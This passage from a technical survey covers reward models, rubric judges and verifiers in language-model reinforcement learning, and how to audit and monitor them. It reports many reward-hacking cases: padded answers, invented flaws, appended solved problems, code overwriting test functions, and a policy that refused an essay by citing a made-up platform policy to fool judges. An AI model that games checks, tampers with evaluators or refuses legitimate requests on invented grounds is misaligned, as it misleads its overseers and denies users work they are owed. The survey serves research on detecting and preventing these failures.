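As with DeepSeek-GRM, the check is exact and the labels are preferences. Here the preferences affect the policy less directly, because they train the rubric writer and the policy is trained only on the resulting scores. Keeping the preferred response out of the writer's input prevents it from fitting the criteria to that response. But the rule still rewards any criterion that tends to separate the two responses. If preferred responses are usually longer, a criterion such as "covers the topic in detail" could earn the reward without making the rubric more faithful to the task. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* treats faithfulness to the task and separating the responses as distinct targets, and measures both.

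*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar gap when training a model to write rubrics for emotional-support conversations. A rubric could rank the preferred reply higher without giving the most weight to what that reply did, such as comforting the person. A second reward therefore compares the order of the rubric's weights with the support strategies in the preferred reply.

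### Using a reference answer

Some open questions have a reference answer that a correct response could express in many ways. When Liu and colleagues gave the reference answer to the judge, DeepSeek-GRM, its score on the correctness benchmark rose from 59.8 to 91.6. The score rose from 68.8 to 97.5 on the benchmark's mathematics questions, and from 59.8 to 75.9 on instructions about format. The judge is much better at comparing a response with a known answer than at working out for itself whether the response is right.

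Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, remove the judge altogether. Their reward measures how likely the policy's own reasoning makes the reference answer:

1. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The training code deletes the answer and puts the reference in its place.
3. The policy computes the probability of each token of the reference, given the question and the reasoning.
4. The code averages these probabilities.
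5. It subtracts the same average computed without the reasoning, and sets any negative result to zero.

If the policy, after reasoning, gives the three tokens of a reference answer probabilities of 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is 0.55. If the average without reasoning is 0.30, the reward is the difference, 0.25. The subtraction stops the policy from earning a high reward on questions whose answer it finds likely even without reasoning.

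VeriFree, a method from another group, uses the probability of the whole reference answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. In the example, this product is 0.0315. If the first probability drops from 0.05 to 0.01, perhaps because the policy would have used a synonym, the product falls to a fifth of its value, while the average falls from 0.55 to 0.54. Yu and colleagues report that VeriFree therefore leaves out reference answers of seven tokens or more. When they replaced their own method's average token probability with the likelihood of the whole answer, the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5.

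Yu and colleagues tested whether the probability reward agrees with human judgment by having annotators mark eight responses to each of 50 mathematics and 50 general questions. They computed the ROC-AUC, the probability that a correct response gets a higher reward than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On general questions, a rule reached 0.61 and a trained verifier 0.69. They put the probability reward at least 20% above the verifier, which means about 0.9 if the gain is in percentage points and about 0.83 if it is relative. On mathematics, the rule reached 0.95, which left little room for improvement. The probability reward also had almost no correlation with response length (−0.06 on average), so it does not seem to share the bias towards long answers that many learned reward models have.

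The probability reward improved training less than it improved agreement. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.9 on seven benchmarks before training, 53.6 after training with the probability reward, and 52.6 after training with a rule. A model that another group had trained with a learned verifier scored 52.0, and VeriFree scored 49.4. The advantage over the rule was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 42.3 with the probability reward and 38.5 with the rule.

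Because the substitution in step 2 deletes each response's own answer, two responses with the same reasoning earn the same reward even if one ends in the right answer and the other in a wrong one. The method relies on good reasoning leading to a good answer. VeriFree adds a separate fine-tuning loss to its reward. Neither method helps with a poem or a letter, which has no reference answer. The probability of one particular wording would also be a poor measure of a long essay's quality, because the essay can be good in many other ways.

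### A verifier for proofs and a second model to check it

DeepSeek excluded proofs from R1's training, but returned to them in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to mark proofs written in ordinary language, without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, generated candidate proofs, and had mathematicians mark a sample of them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier writes a list of the problems it finds and then a score s′. Its reward, if the format is right, is

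1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the mathematicians' mark.

Shao and colleagues noticed that, under this rule, when a proof deserves 0, the verifier can list a nonexistent flaw, give the proof 0 and still receive the full reward. They therefore had experts mark the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward is now the product of the format check, the score above and the meta-verifier's mark, so listing a nonexistent flaw can reduce the reward to zero.

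With this change, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had been trained on the meta-verifier's marks. The increase is therefore in training reward, and it would look the same if the verifier had learned to earn high marks by reporting flaws that sound real but aren't.

The policy that writes proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward combines the verifier's score for the proof, with a weight of 0.76, and a score for the self-assessment, with a weight of 0.24. If the format is right and the meta-verifier fully accepts the self-assessment, the rewards come out as follows:

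| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model receives some reward for honestly admitting that its proof fails. Before this training, a model asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. When every proof in a group fails, a response can get a positive advantage only through a better self-assessment.

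As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to find. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Shao and colleagues therefore retrain the verifier on new proofs in every round. To label a proof, they sample many analyses of it and use the meta-verifier to check the flaws described in them. The proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses support, or 1 if no flaw is confirmed. They discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. They say the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure.

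The best evidence for the verifier comes from outside the training loop. For each competition problem, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs and spent up to 16 rounds improving those the verifier scored highest. Mathematicians then graded the best proofs, accepting complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and awarding 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. Because this search favours proofs that the verifier overrates, large exploitable flaws would probably have led to high-scoring proofs that the mathematicians rejected. But the two contests had only 18 problems, and DeepSeek used its own verifier to compare its model's single attempts with those of other companies' models.

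### What DeepSeek uses now

DeepSeek has changed its reward for general requests with almost every release. For V3, in December 2024, the model judged open-ended answers itself and combined its judgments by vote. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives its accuracy on Reward Bench as 87.0%, or 89.6% with six votes. For R1, a month later, DeepSeek used conventional reward models, but only in the last 400 training steps because of reward hacking.

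*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and agent tasks, adding a length penalty and the language-consistency reward. It combined all of this in one stage of reinforcement learning lasting thousands of steps, so it appears to have dropped the 400-step limit on learned rewards. The description of the new reward includes no claims or data about reward hacking.

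With V4, DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models entirely. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself acts as the generative reward model, scoring responses with the help of rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. This addresses the R1 paper's objection that a separate reward model takes substantial resources to retrain as the policy changes. The report also says that the design needs few human annotations and results in "highly robust scoring" because the judge draws on the model's own reasoning, but it gives no measurements of that robustness. Comparing the judge's scores during training with human ratings of the same responses would test the claim directly.

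The rewards also affect the released V4 less directly. DeepSeek used them to train more than ten specialist models, then trained one final model to imitate all the specialists on responses the final model generated itself. The final model never trains against the judge, but it presumably copies whatever habits the specialists picked up from training on the judge's scores.

DeepSeek has been turning open tasks into checkable ones. For V3.2, an automated agent wrote 4,417 tasks and programs to verify their solutions. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated restaurants and a budget that depends on the price of the hotel. Such a plan is hard to find but can be checked with a few lines of code. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new training algorithm and credits essentially all of its gains to larger, more varied and more verifiable sets of synthetic tasks and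 environments. Its account of this pipeline does not discuss hacking. These checkers have the usual limitation of rules, since the one for the trip can confirm the budget but would accept a dull itinerary.

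## What happens when a model trains against a generative judge or a rubric

DeepSeek has not published measurements of how reliable its judges remained while a policy trained against them. Other groups have measured this with smaller policies, usually by scoring the same responses with a judge not used in training.

### One rubric, two judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate a judge's mistakes from a rubric's omissions. They used GRPO to train separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria. They trained twice in each field, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

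Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's responses to 300 held-out questions against the same criteria. On medical responses from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria and the weak judge on 82.9%. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. On science responses, it wrongly credited 19.8%.

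To see what training was teaching, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it:

| Field | Weak judge, first and last measurement | Strong judge, range over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% wrong | 15–21% wrong |
| Science | 63% → 75% wrong | 19–28% wrong |

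The share of wrong credits can rise even if the policy is not getting better at fooling the judge. If the judge wrongly credits 10 new criteria in every interval while the number of real improvements falls from 16 to 5, the share rises from 38% to 67%. But the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off, so the wrong credits were accumulating. In medicine, the share followed the same course for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting near 39% and ending about 25 points higher.

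Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The score of the policy trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the policy ended at 0.316. Even with the weak judge, the policy ended better than it started, at least as measured by another rubric.

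Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36.0%, the criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied or had left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. The instructions told both judges to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it.

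The panel is not clearly more accurate than the strong judge. On about 3,200 medical criteria marked by experts, the panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5 out of 100 on macro-F1, which weighs passes and fails equally. The strong judge scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. Some of the credits counted as the strong judge's mistakes may therefore be the panel's mistakes.

### What the rubric left out

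Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, their ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
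| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics rewarded responses mainly for what they included. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that test whether claims are true or penalize unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. After weighting, the first change added about 13 points of reward and the second subtracted less than 0.2. Responses became 2.8 times as long and made more false claims.

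This can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes. A response could meet all three criteria of the warfarin rubric in the previous section, add ten more drug interactions, some of them invented, and still get full marks.

The instructions for judging without the rubric may have enlarged the effect. They asked the panel to pay special attention to factual correctness, and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate response. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but the long list with errors also matches how the policy's responses had changed in training. No doctors compared the two sets of responses.

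A better judge reduced the damage. In a comparison across all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with more criteria against errors and padding, so the evidence that the rubric's weights explain the damage is only correlational. They also trained only once per setting.

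### When the trusted judge is fooled too

Checking a policy with a better judge works only as long as the policy cannot fool that judge too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the medical experiment, as their trusted judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of its scores. Some of the small judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first, which they had learned by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps.

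The policies hacked every judge that scored directly, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies reached the top score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while the trusted judge's score rose and then fell, as in the 2022 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

With the reasoning judges, the trusted judge's score kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues found the reason by reading the responses. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade the essay. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned the essay. Liu and colleagues found the same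 strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected. The trusted judge still gave high scores after they rewrote its instructions to target the pattern.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark by comparing pairs of responses. On creative writing, the Llama policy won 89.6% of comparisons, against 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. This policy made up extra requirements that its own response met and the other response did not, and attributed them to the user's request.

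A judge's agreement with the trusted judge did not predict these outcomes. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter direct judge using rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.7, and the policies still exploited it in the ordinary way. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that led to the refusals scored 85.9. A version of that judge trained without imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning scored 85.1, and its policies fooled only the judge they trained on. The small judge probably copied the trusted judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the same responses fooled both. If so, an evaluator loses much of its value as an independent check once developers have used it to teach the training judge.

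The late jump also makes Mahmoud and colleagues' result with a strong judge less reassuring. Their medical runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, so a policy might have learned to fool GPT-OSS-120B with more training. The tasks, batch sizes and KL penalties differed too much to estimate when that might have happened.

### Which biases a policy finds

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. The training reward was an ordinary rubric score plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature in the response. They trained Qwen3-4B in eight runs, on medical questions or on prompts with detailed instructions, and recorded when the planted bias took hold:

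| Rewarded feature | Prompts | Odds ratio | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessing phrases | Instructions | not reported | never |
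| A fixed format | Medical | not reported | never |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Features that were more common in good responses took hold early because training for quality also reinforced them. Egashira and colleagues' trigger words spread in much the same way. Self-praise was more common in bad responses and took hold hundreds of steps later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two biases never exploited were too rare in their fields for the policy to find in time.

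DeepSeek's limit of 400 steps for R1 would have stopped both self-praise runs before the hacking began, but not the other four runs. Although steps in such different runs are not really comparable, hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 with the same policy and judge model, so a fixed limit offers little guarantee of stopping a run in time.

After that, a bias spread faster when the policy could produce the feature more easily. Within 100 steps, the share of responses containing the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in every exploited run except the one with the fixed format. When prompted directly, Qwen3-4B produced that format correctly only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

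Training with the ordinary score alone raised the policy's HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4. When training also rewarded self-praise, the result fell to 36.1. Arena-Hard's judge again failed to detect some of the damage, giving 10.5 to the policy trained for self-praise on the instruction prompts and 8.5 to the policy trained without a planted bias.

### Exploits that follow from the formula

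Training against a judge requires a formula that turns its verdicts into a numerical reward, and that formula can create weaknesses of its own. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter generative process reward model for mathematics. It explains and marks each step of a solution, then gives the whole solution a verdict y of 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). They used this reward model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found three exploits, each resulting from how they computed the reward.

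When the reward was simply y, the policy appended an unrelated, already solved problem to its response. The judge assessed that problem instead and gave full marks, because nothing in the formula tied its verdict to the question asked. Accuracy on the real problems dropped to nearly zero. The fix was to give zero reward unless the response had exactly one answer section and one boxed answer, with nothing after them.

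In another version, a solution with k correct steps out of n earned

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

A wrong solution with three correct steps and one error earns a reward of 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the policy splits the three correct steps into 19 smaller ones, the reward rises to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. The policy learned to break simple operations into many steps in this way. This behavior also made it ineffective to penalize only the incorrect steps of a failed solution, because the judge marked few steps as incorrect in very long solutions.

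A third formula gave the opposite incentive. Each correct step in a solution of K steps was worth 1/K. The training code subtracted the average step reward, divided by the standard deviation, and credited each step with its own result plus those of all later steps. The division affects every step alike, so this example omits it. If the average is 0.1, each step in a solution with five correct steps is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the first step is credited with 0.5 and the last with 0.1. A correct solution written as a single step is credited with 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The policy therefore put whole solutions into one step.

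A developer can also limit what the language model judges. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for agents that work in a simulated smartphone. It compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with the actions an annotator specified. Identifiers must match exactly, and the actions must come at the right time and in a valid order. A language model judges only flexible content, such as the text of a message, and Froger and colleagues added checks against agents hacking this step.

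On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs the verifier accepted were real successes, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model judging the whole run alone. The comparison used recorded runs, so it does not show how accurate either verifier would remain when used as a reward.

### The policy as its own judge

In the limiting case, the policy judges its own responses. With majority voting, it writes several responses to a question, and the most common final answer serves as the answer key. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

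Rewarding the majority answer can look accurate at first. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, only 37% of the majority answers were right early in training, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose that all 16 responses to a question are wrong and two of them happen to agree. The other 14 correctly receive 0, so 87.5% of the rewards are right. But the two that agree are the only responses with a positive advantage, and at +2.65 it pushes the model strongly towards their wrong answer. Once 15 of the 16 responses give that answer, only one reward in 16 is right.

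In a majority-voting run from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), about 80% of the rewards were right at first. About 260 steps later, only 48% were right, even though the policy was earning more reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, every reward in that study derived from the policy itself eventually caused a collapse when training used a large set of questions. Even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps. In a run by Rahman and colleagues, majority voting matched training with an answer key for 150 steps, then collapsed as the policy learned to give identical wrong answers.

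Small sets of questions are safer. Gupta and Joshi cite a gain from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although that model may have seen some of the problems before. Average scores can also hide losses. In another study of three models, average accuracy stayed level or rose, even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%.

DeepSeek-V4 also judges its own responses, but it uses rubrics and is trained as a judge, so its judgments draw on more than the policy's most common answer. It is an open question whether that is enough to prevent a similar collapse.

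A little outside checking helped substantially in several studies that Gupta and Joshi describe. In one, the majority answer counted only if a Lean proof confirmed it. This worked about as well as training on the true answers for all three models tested. One of them averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks with the proof check and 35.56 with the true answers. In another study, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to check, but not when the problems were chosen at random. A checking tool improved on plain voting even when only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were correct, provided its verdicts were used to adjust the weight of each vote, since using them to throw votes out made the results worse.

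Outside checks were less effective against an error that the policy could trigger at will. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed arithmetic checkers with a correct one. When training would otherwise have levelled off early, using the correct checker every tenth step was enough to prevent this, though learning was still slower. When the policy would otherwise have collapsed, they needed the correct checker every second step, and the policy still kept producing the trigger.

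### Judges that improved the policy

Some judges did improve the policies trained on them, and one did better than an answer key. Once the appended problems were ruled out and y was the only reward, Rahman and colleagues' judge raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, while training on the true answers reached 43.9%. A judge that reads every step can reject a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, which an answer key cannot do. The judge's lead is less certain than the averages suggest, because on both AIME sets it amounts to a single problem.

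Training against that judge led to a score of 41.1% on three of the benchmarks when it explained each mark, and 34.0% when it marked the steps without explanations. Huang and colleagues' hacked verifier also reasoned before its verdict, so reasoning alone does not protect a judge from being hacked. However, that verifier was much smaller than its policy, while Rahman and colleagues' judge was twice the size of their policy.

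Size alone does not explain the difference either, since 4-billion-parameter policies hacked a 14-billion-parameter direct judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a checklist judge that was less accurate on a standard benchmark than specialized reward models but trained better policies. They also cite a comparison in which rubrics written using a reference answer led to a HealthBench score of 35.9, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without one. In another study, judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the policy, while judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse than before training.

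Most of the successful judges assessed only one step or one criterion at a time, and a reference answer or a program limited the errors that several of them could make. None of these experiments tested a judge over the thousands of steps that DeepSeek now uses. The longest run described here in which a judge set the whole score lasted about 1,200 steps, and its policy had stopped answering by step 1,100.

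## How to test a reward before training and watch for drift during it

A developer following the scores in that last run would have seen nothing wrong, because the trusted judge's score rose along with the reward while the policy learned to refuse requests. Finding such a fault takes evidence other than the scores, which is easiest to collect before training, when no policy has yet learned to exploit the reward.

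### Score responses of known quality

For the first test, the developer collects prompts with several responses of known quality, such as a good answer, a partial one, a padded one, a wrong one and an empty one. The developer then scores them all with the reward and computes the selection error and the gap. The selection error is the probability that the worse of two responses with different true rewards gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half an error. The gap is the average of the score minus the true reward, so it is positive when the verifier scores too high on average and negative when it scores too low.

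The access-control task described earlier gives an example. Suppose that a decision depends on three features of a request, and that the verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle it. The true reward is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the cited features that matter and R is the share of the decisive features that the explanation cites. The scores in the last column are invented but follow the verifier's logic:

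| Explanation | P | R | True reward | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the three decisive features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: those three and five others | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| C: two of the three | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The verifier correctly ranks A above C, ties A with B, and wrongly ranks B above C. The selection error is therefore (0 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5, and the gap is +0.15. Subtracting 0.3 from every score would change the gap to −0.15 but leave the selection error at 0.5. It would also leave GRPO's advantages unchanged, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score.

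Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether these numbers predict what happens in training. A request in their task has ten features with 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can try them all and compute exactly which features decide each case. They audited flawed verifiers on explanations of 60 decisions, then trained the same policy with each verifier for 150 steps. The policy's true reward was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two results, they come from two random seeds:

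| Verifier | Selection error | Gap | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | none | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision word | 0.504 | generous | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough | 0.208 | generous | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks that the decisive features are cited | 0.132 | generous | 0.692 |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | generous | 0.844, 0.806 |
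| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | strict | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% at random | 0.143 | strict | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% at random | 0.308 | strict | 0.641 |

The policy exploited the two generous verifiers that ignore extra citations. Training with the sufficiency check produced the padded explanations described earlier, and training with the check that the decisive features are cited ended with a verifier score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692. The check of the decision word gave almost no signal, so the policy ended close to where it had started. Random errors weakened learning, and error rates of 15% or more left the policy worse than it had started.

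A verifier's scores can be far off without doing harm if it ranks responses correctly. One verifier used an outdated list of access rules, and by the end of its two runs it scored explanations 0.31 and 0.38 too low. The policies still reached 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as with the exact reward. A language model used as a judge had a selection error of only 0.090 in the audit, and the policy trained on it ended at 0.865, even though the judge gave the untrained policy 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731.

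Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results:

loss of true reward ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with unequal rewards

Here the loss is measured against training on the exact reward, and β is 1.81 for generous verifiers and 0.77 for strict ones. A short pilot run supplies the last factor. The difference in β is hard to see in the final scores, because 15% random misreading did about as much harm as a generous check with a similar selection error. But the generous check gave equal rewards in half of the steps, so it did that harm with half as many updates. Its score also stayed nearly perfect despite the harm, whereas the noisy verifier's score fell.

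The formula is unsuitable for forecasting the size of a loss. Arunkumar and colleagues trained only policies with 4 billion parameters or fewer, used one family of tasks, and ran several of the verifiers only once. When they repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, the loss from checking only for sufficiency was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. They ruled out several explanations for the difference but did not find the cause. The values of β also fell, to 0.565 and 0.175, although generous verifiers again did more harm.

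The amount of exploitation also depended on the strength of the policy. The second model barely exploited the sufficiency check when it started at a true reward of 0.672, but its true reward fell by 0.087 when more preparation had raised the starting value to 0.764. A stronger policy can therefore exploit a reward that seemed safe in a pilot with a weak one. The audit is best used to choose between candidate rewards.

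### Look for mistakes nobody thought to include

A fixed set of test responses reveals only the kinds of error that its designer thought of. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. A test set with only small numbers would miss this error.

Developers can find such errors by sampling the policy's responses before training and marking them with a more trusted check. Egashira and colleagues used 16 responses to each of 640 questions, 10,240 in all, to estimate how common various phrases were and whether they came with better or worse answers. They already knew which phrase their flawed checker would reward. A developer wouldn't know this in advance, but can look for what the wrongly accepted responses have in common. The audit of leaky unit tests described earlier also needed only 16 programs per exercise.

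Another way to test a reward is to attack its checker. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated attacker tried to find wrong programs that passed the tests for sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems. It succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. Exploitable tasks can be cheap to fix. An automated procedure in the same study fixed 9 of 11 for $3.60.

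### What to record during training

A reward that looks safe before training still needs watching, because the policy's behaviour can change quickly. *Steering RL Training*, a forum post, describes experiments with Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which the submitted code could overwrite the function that runs the tests. Before training, the policy overwrote the function, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. In every run without a safeguard, the policy found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained policies exploited it 79% of the time.

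The most useful thing to record is a more trusted score on a fixed set of new prompts, plotted beside the training reward. Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring the verifier's error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

A combined score can hide damage even when it is computed exactly. Arunkumar and colleagues took the policy that had learned to pad its explanations and tested it on real access-control rules it had not seen. It cited nearly every feature, yet got the highest combined score of any version, 0.779, because only its precision was poor. Recording precision and recall separately would have shown the problem.

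Output length, the share of text in the intended language and the share of questions left unanswered are very easy to record, and each can reveal drift that the reward misses, such as R1's mixing of languages. None is enough on its own, so it also helps to count something specific to the task. The padded explanations had normal word counts, but the number of cited features separated those runs from all the others within the first third of training.

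The share of groups in which every response gets the same reward shows when the policy has stopped learning from the verifier. The policy can still drift then. In one repeat run with the decision-word check, the true reward ended 0.094 lower than in the run with the exact reward, although the training reward stayed near its maximum.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend recording how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, because this rate can fall while first-attempt accuracy still looks good. They advise against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign that training is going well. Monitoring also has to continue after early checks find no problem. In one study they describe, the policy's first attempts to tamper with its evaluator failed and the attempts stopped, but they later resumed and succeeded.

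### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect wrong responses that the verifier accepts. This holds even if the record includes every prompt, response, reward and change to the policy's weights, as long as it contains no other information about correctness.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, every response the verifier accepts is correct. In the other, the verifier accepts the same responses, but some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's rewards, so it produces the same records in both worlds. A monitor that uses only those records must therefore raise an alarm as often in the first world, where nothing is wrong, as in the second.

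The record doesn't show which accepted responses are wrong, even when we know that some are. So no automatic adjustment based on the record is guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct responses.

These are worst-case results, and in practice people can use knowledge that isn't in the record. A person who sees the policy submit an empty answer knows that it is wrong, and would find a sudden drop in length suspicious for the same reason. A model can also supply this knowledge. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, an auditing agent that could not see the training judge flagged all six runs with hacking. But such detectors do much worse on subtle exploits than on crude ones.

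Moya and colleagues also tested what audits can add. They trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits of a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The model could copy a wrong answer included in each prompt, whose last two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

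In other runs, they audited accepted responses for correctness and used the results to adjust each update. The adjustment makes the errors found in the audits less likely, but leaves out any part that would directly change the overall acceptance rate. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The result is impressive, but the audits were free of errors and the policy had only one simple exploit to unlearn. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses in a run the size of R1-Zero's would probably take hundreds of thousands of labels.

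### How many answers to audit

A smaller audit can still put a limit on how often the verifier rewards wrong answers. If a share p of rewarded answers is wrong, the probability of finding no errors in a random sample of n is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean audit leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Rewarded answers audited, all correct | Error rate still possible |
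|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an audit of 200 finds three errors, the true rate could be as high as 3.8%.

A limit of 1.5% may not be low enough. In the Countdown-Code experiments, about 1.2% of the accepted solutions had passed by cheating, and two policies trained on these solutions later cheated most of the time. An audit of 200 of the solutions would have had about a 9% chance of finding no cheating. In the programming runs, where 0.09% of responses exploited the loophole or tried to, a sample of 200 responses from the untrained policy would have had about an 84% chance of including no such response.

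Repeating a modest audit throughout training therefore makes more sense than relying on one large audit at the start. The programming policies discovered the loophole in only about 100 steps, so a gap of several hundred steps between audits could be too long. The calculation requires a random sample. The developer should also audit a second sample of newly rewarded answers to hard prompts, where a false positive has the most influence, but count errors in this sample separately.

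### Limits on the policy's movement

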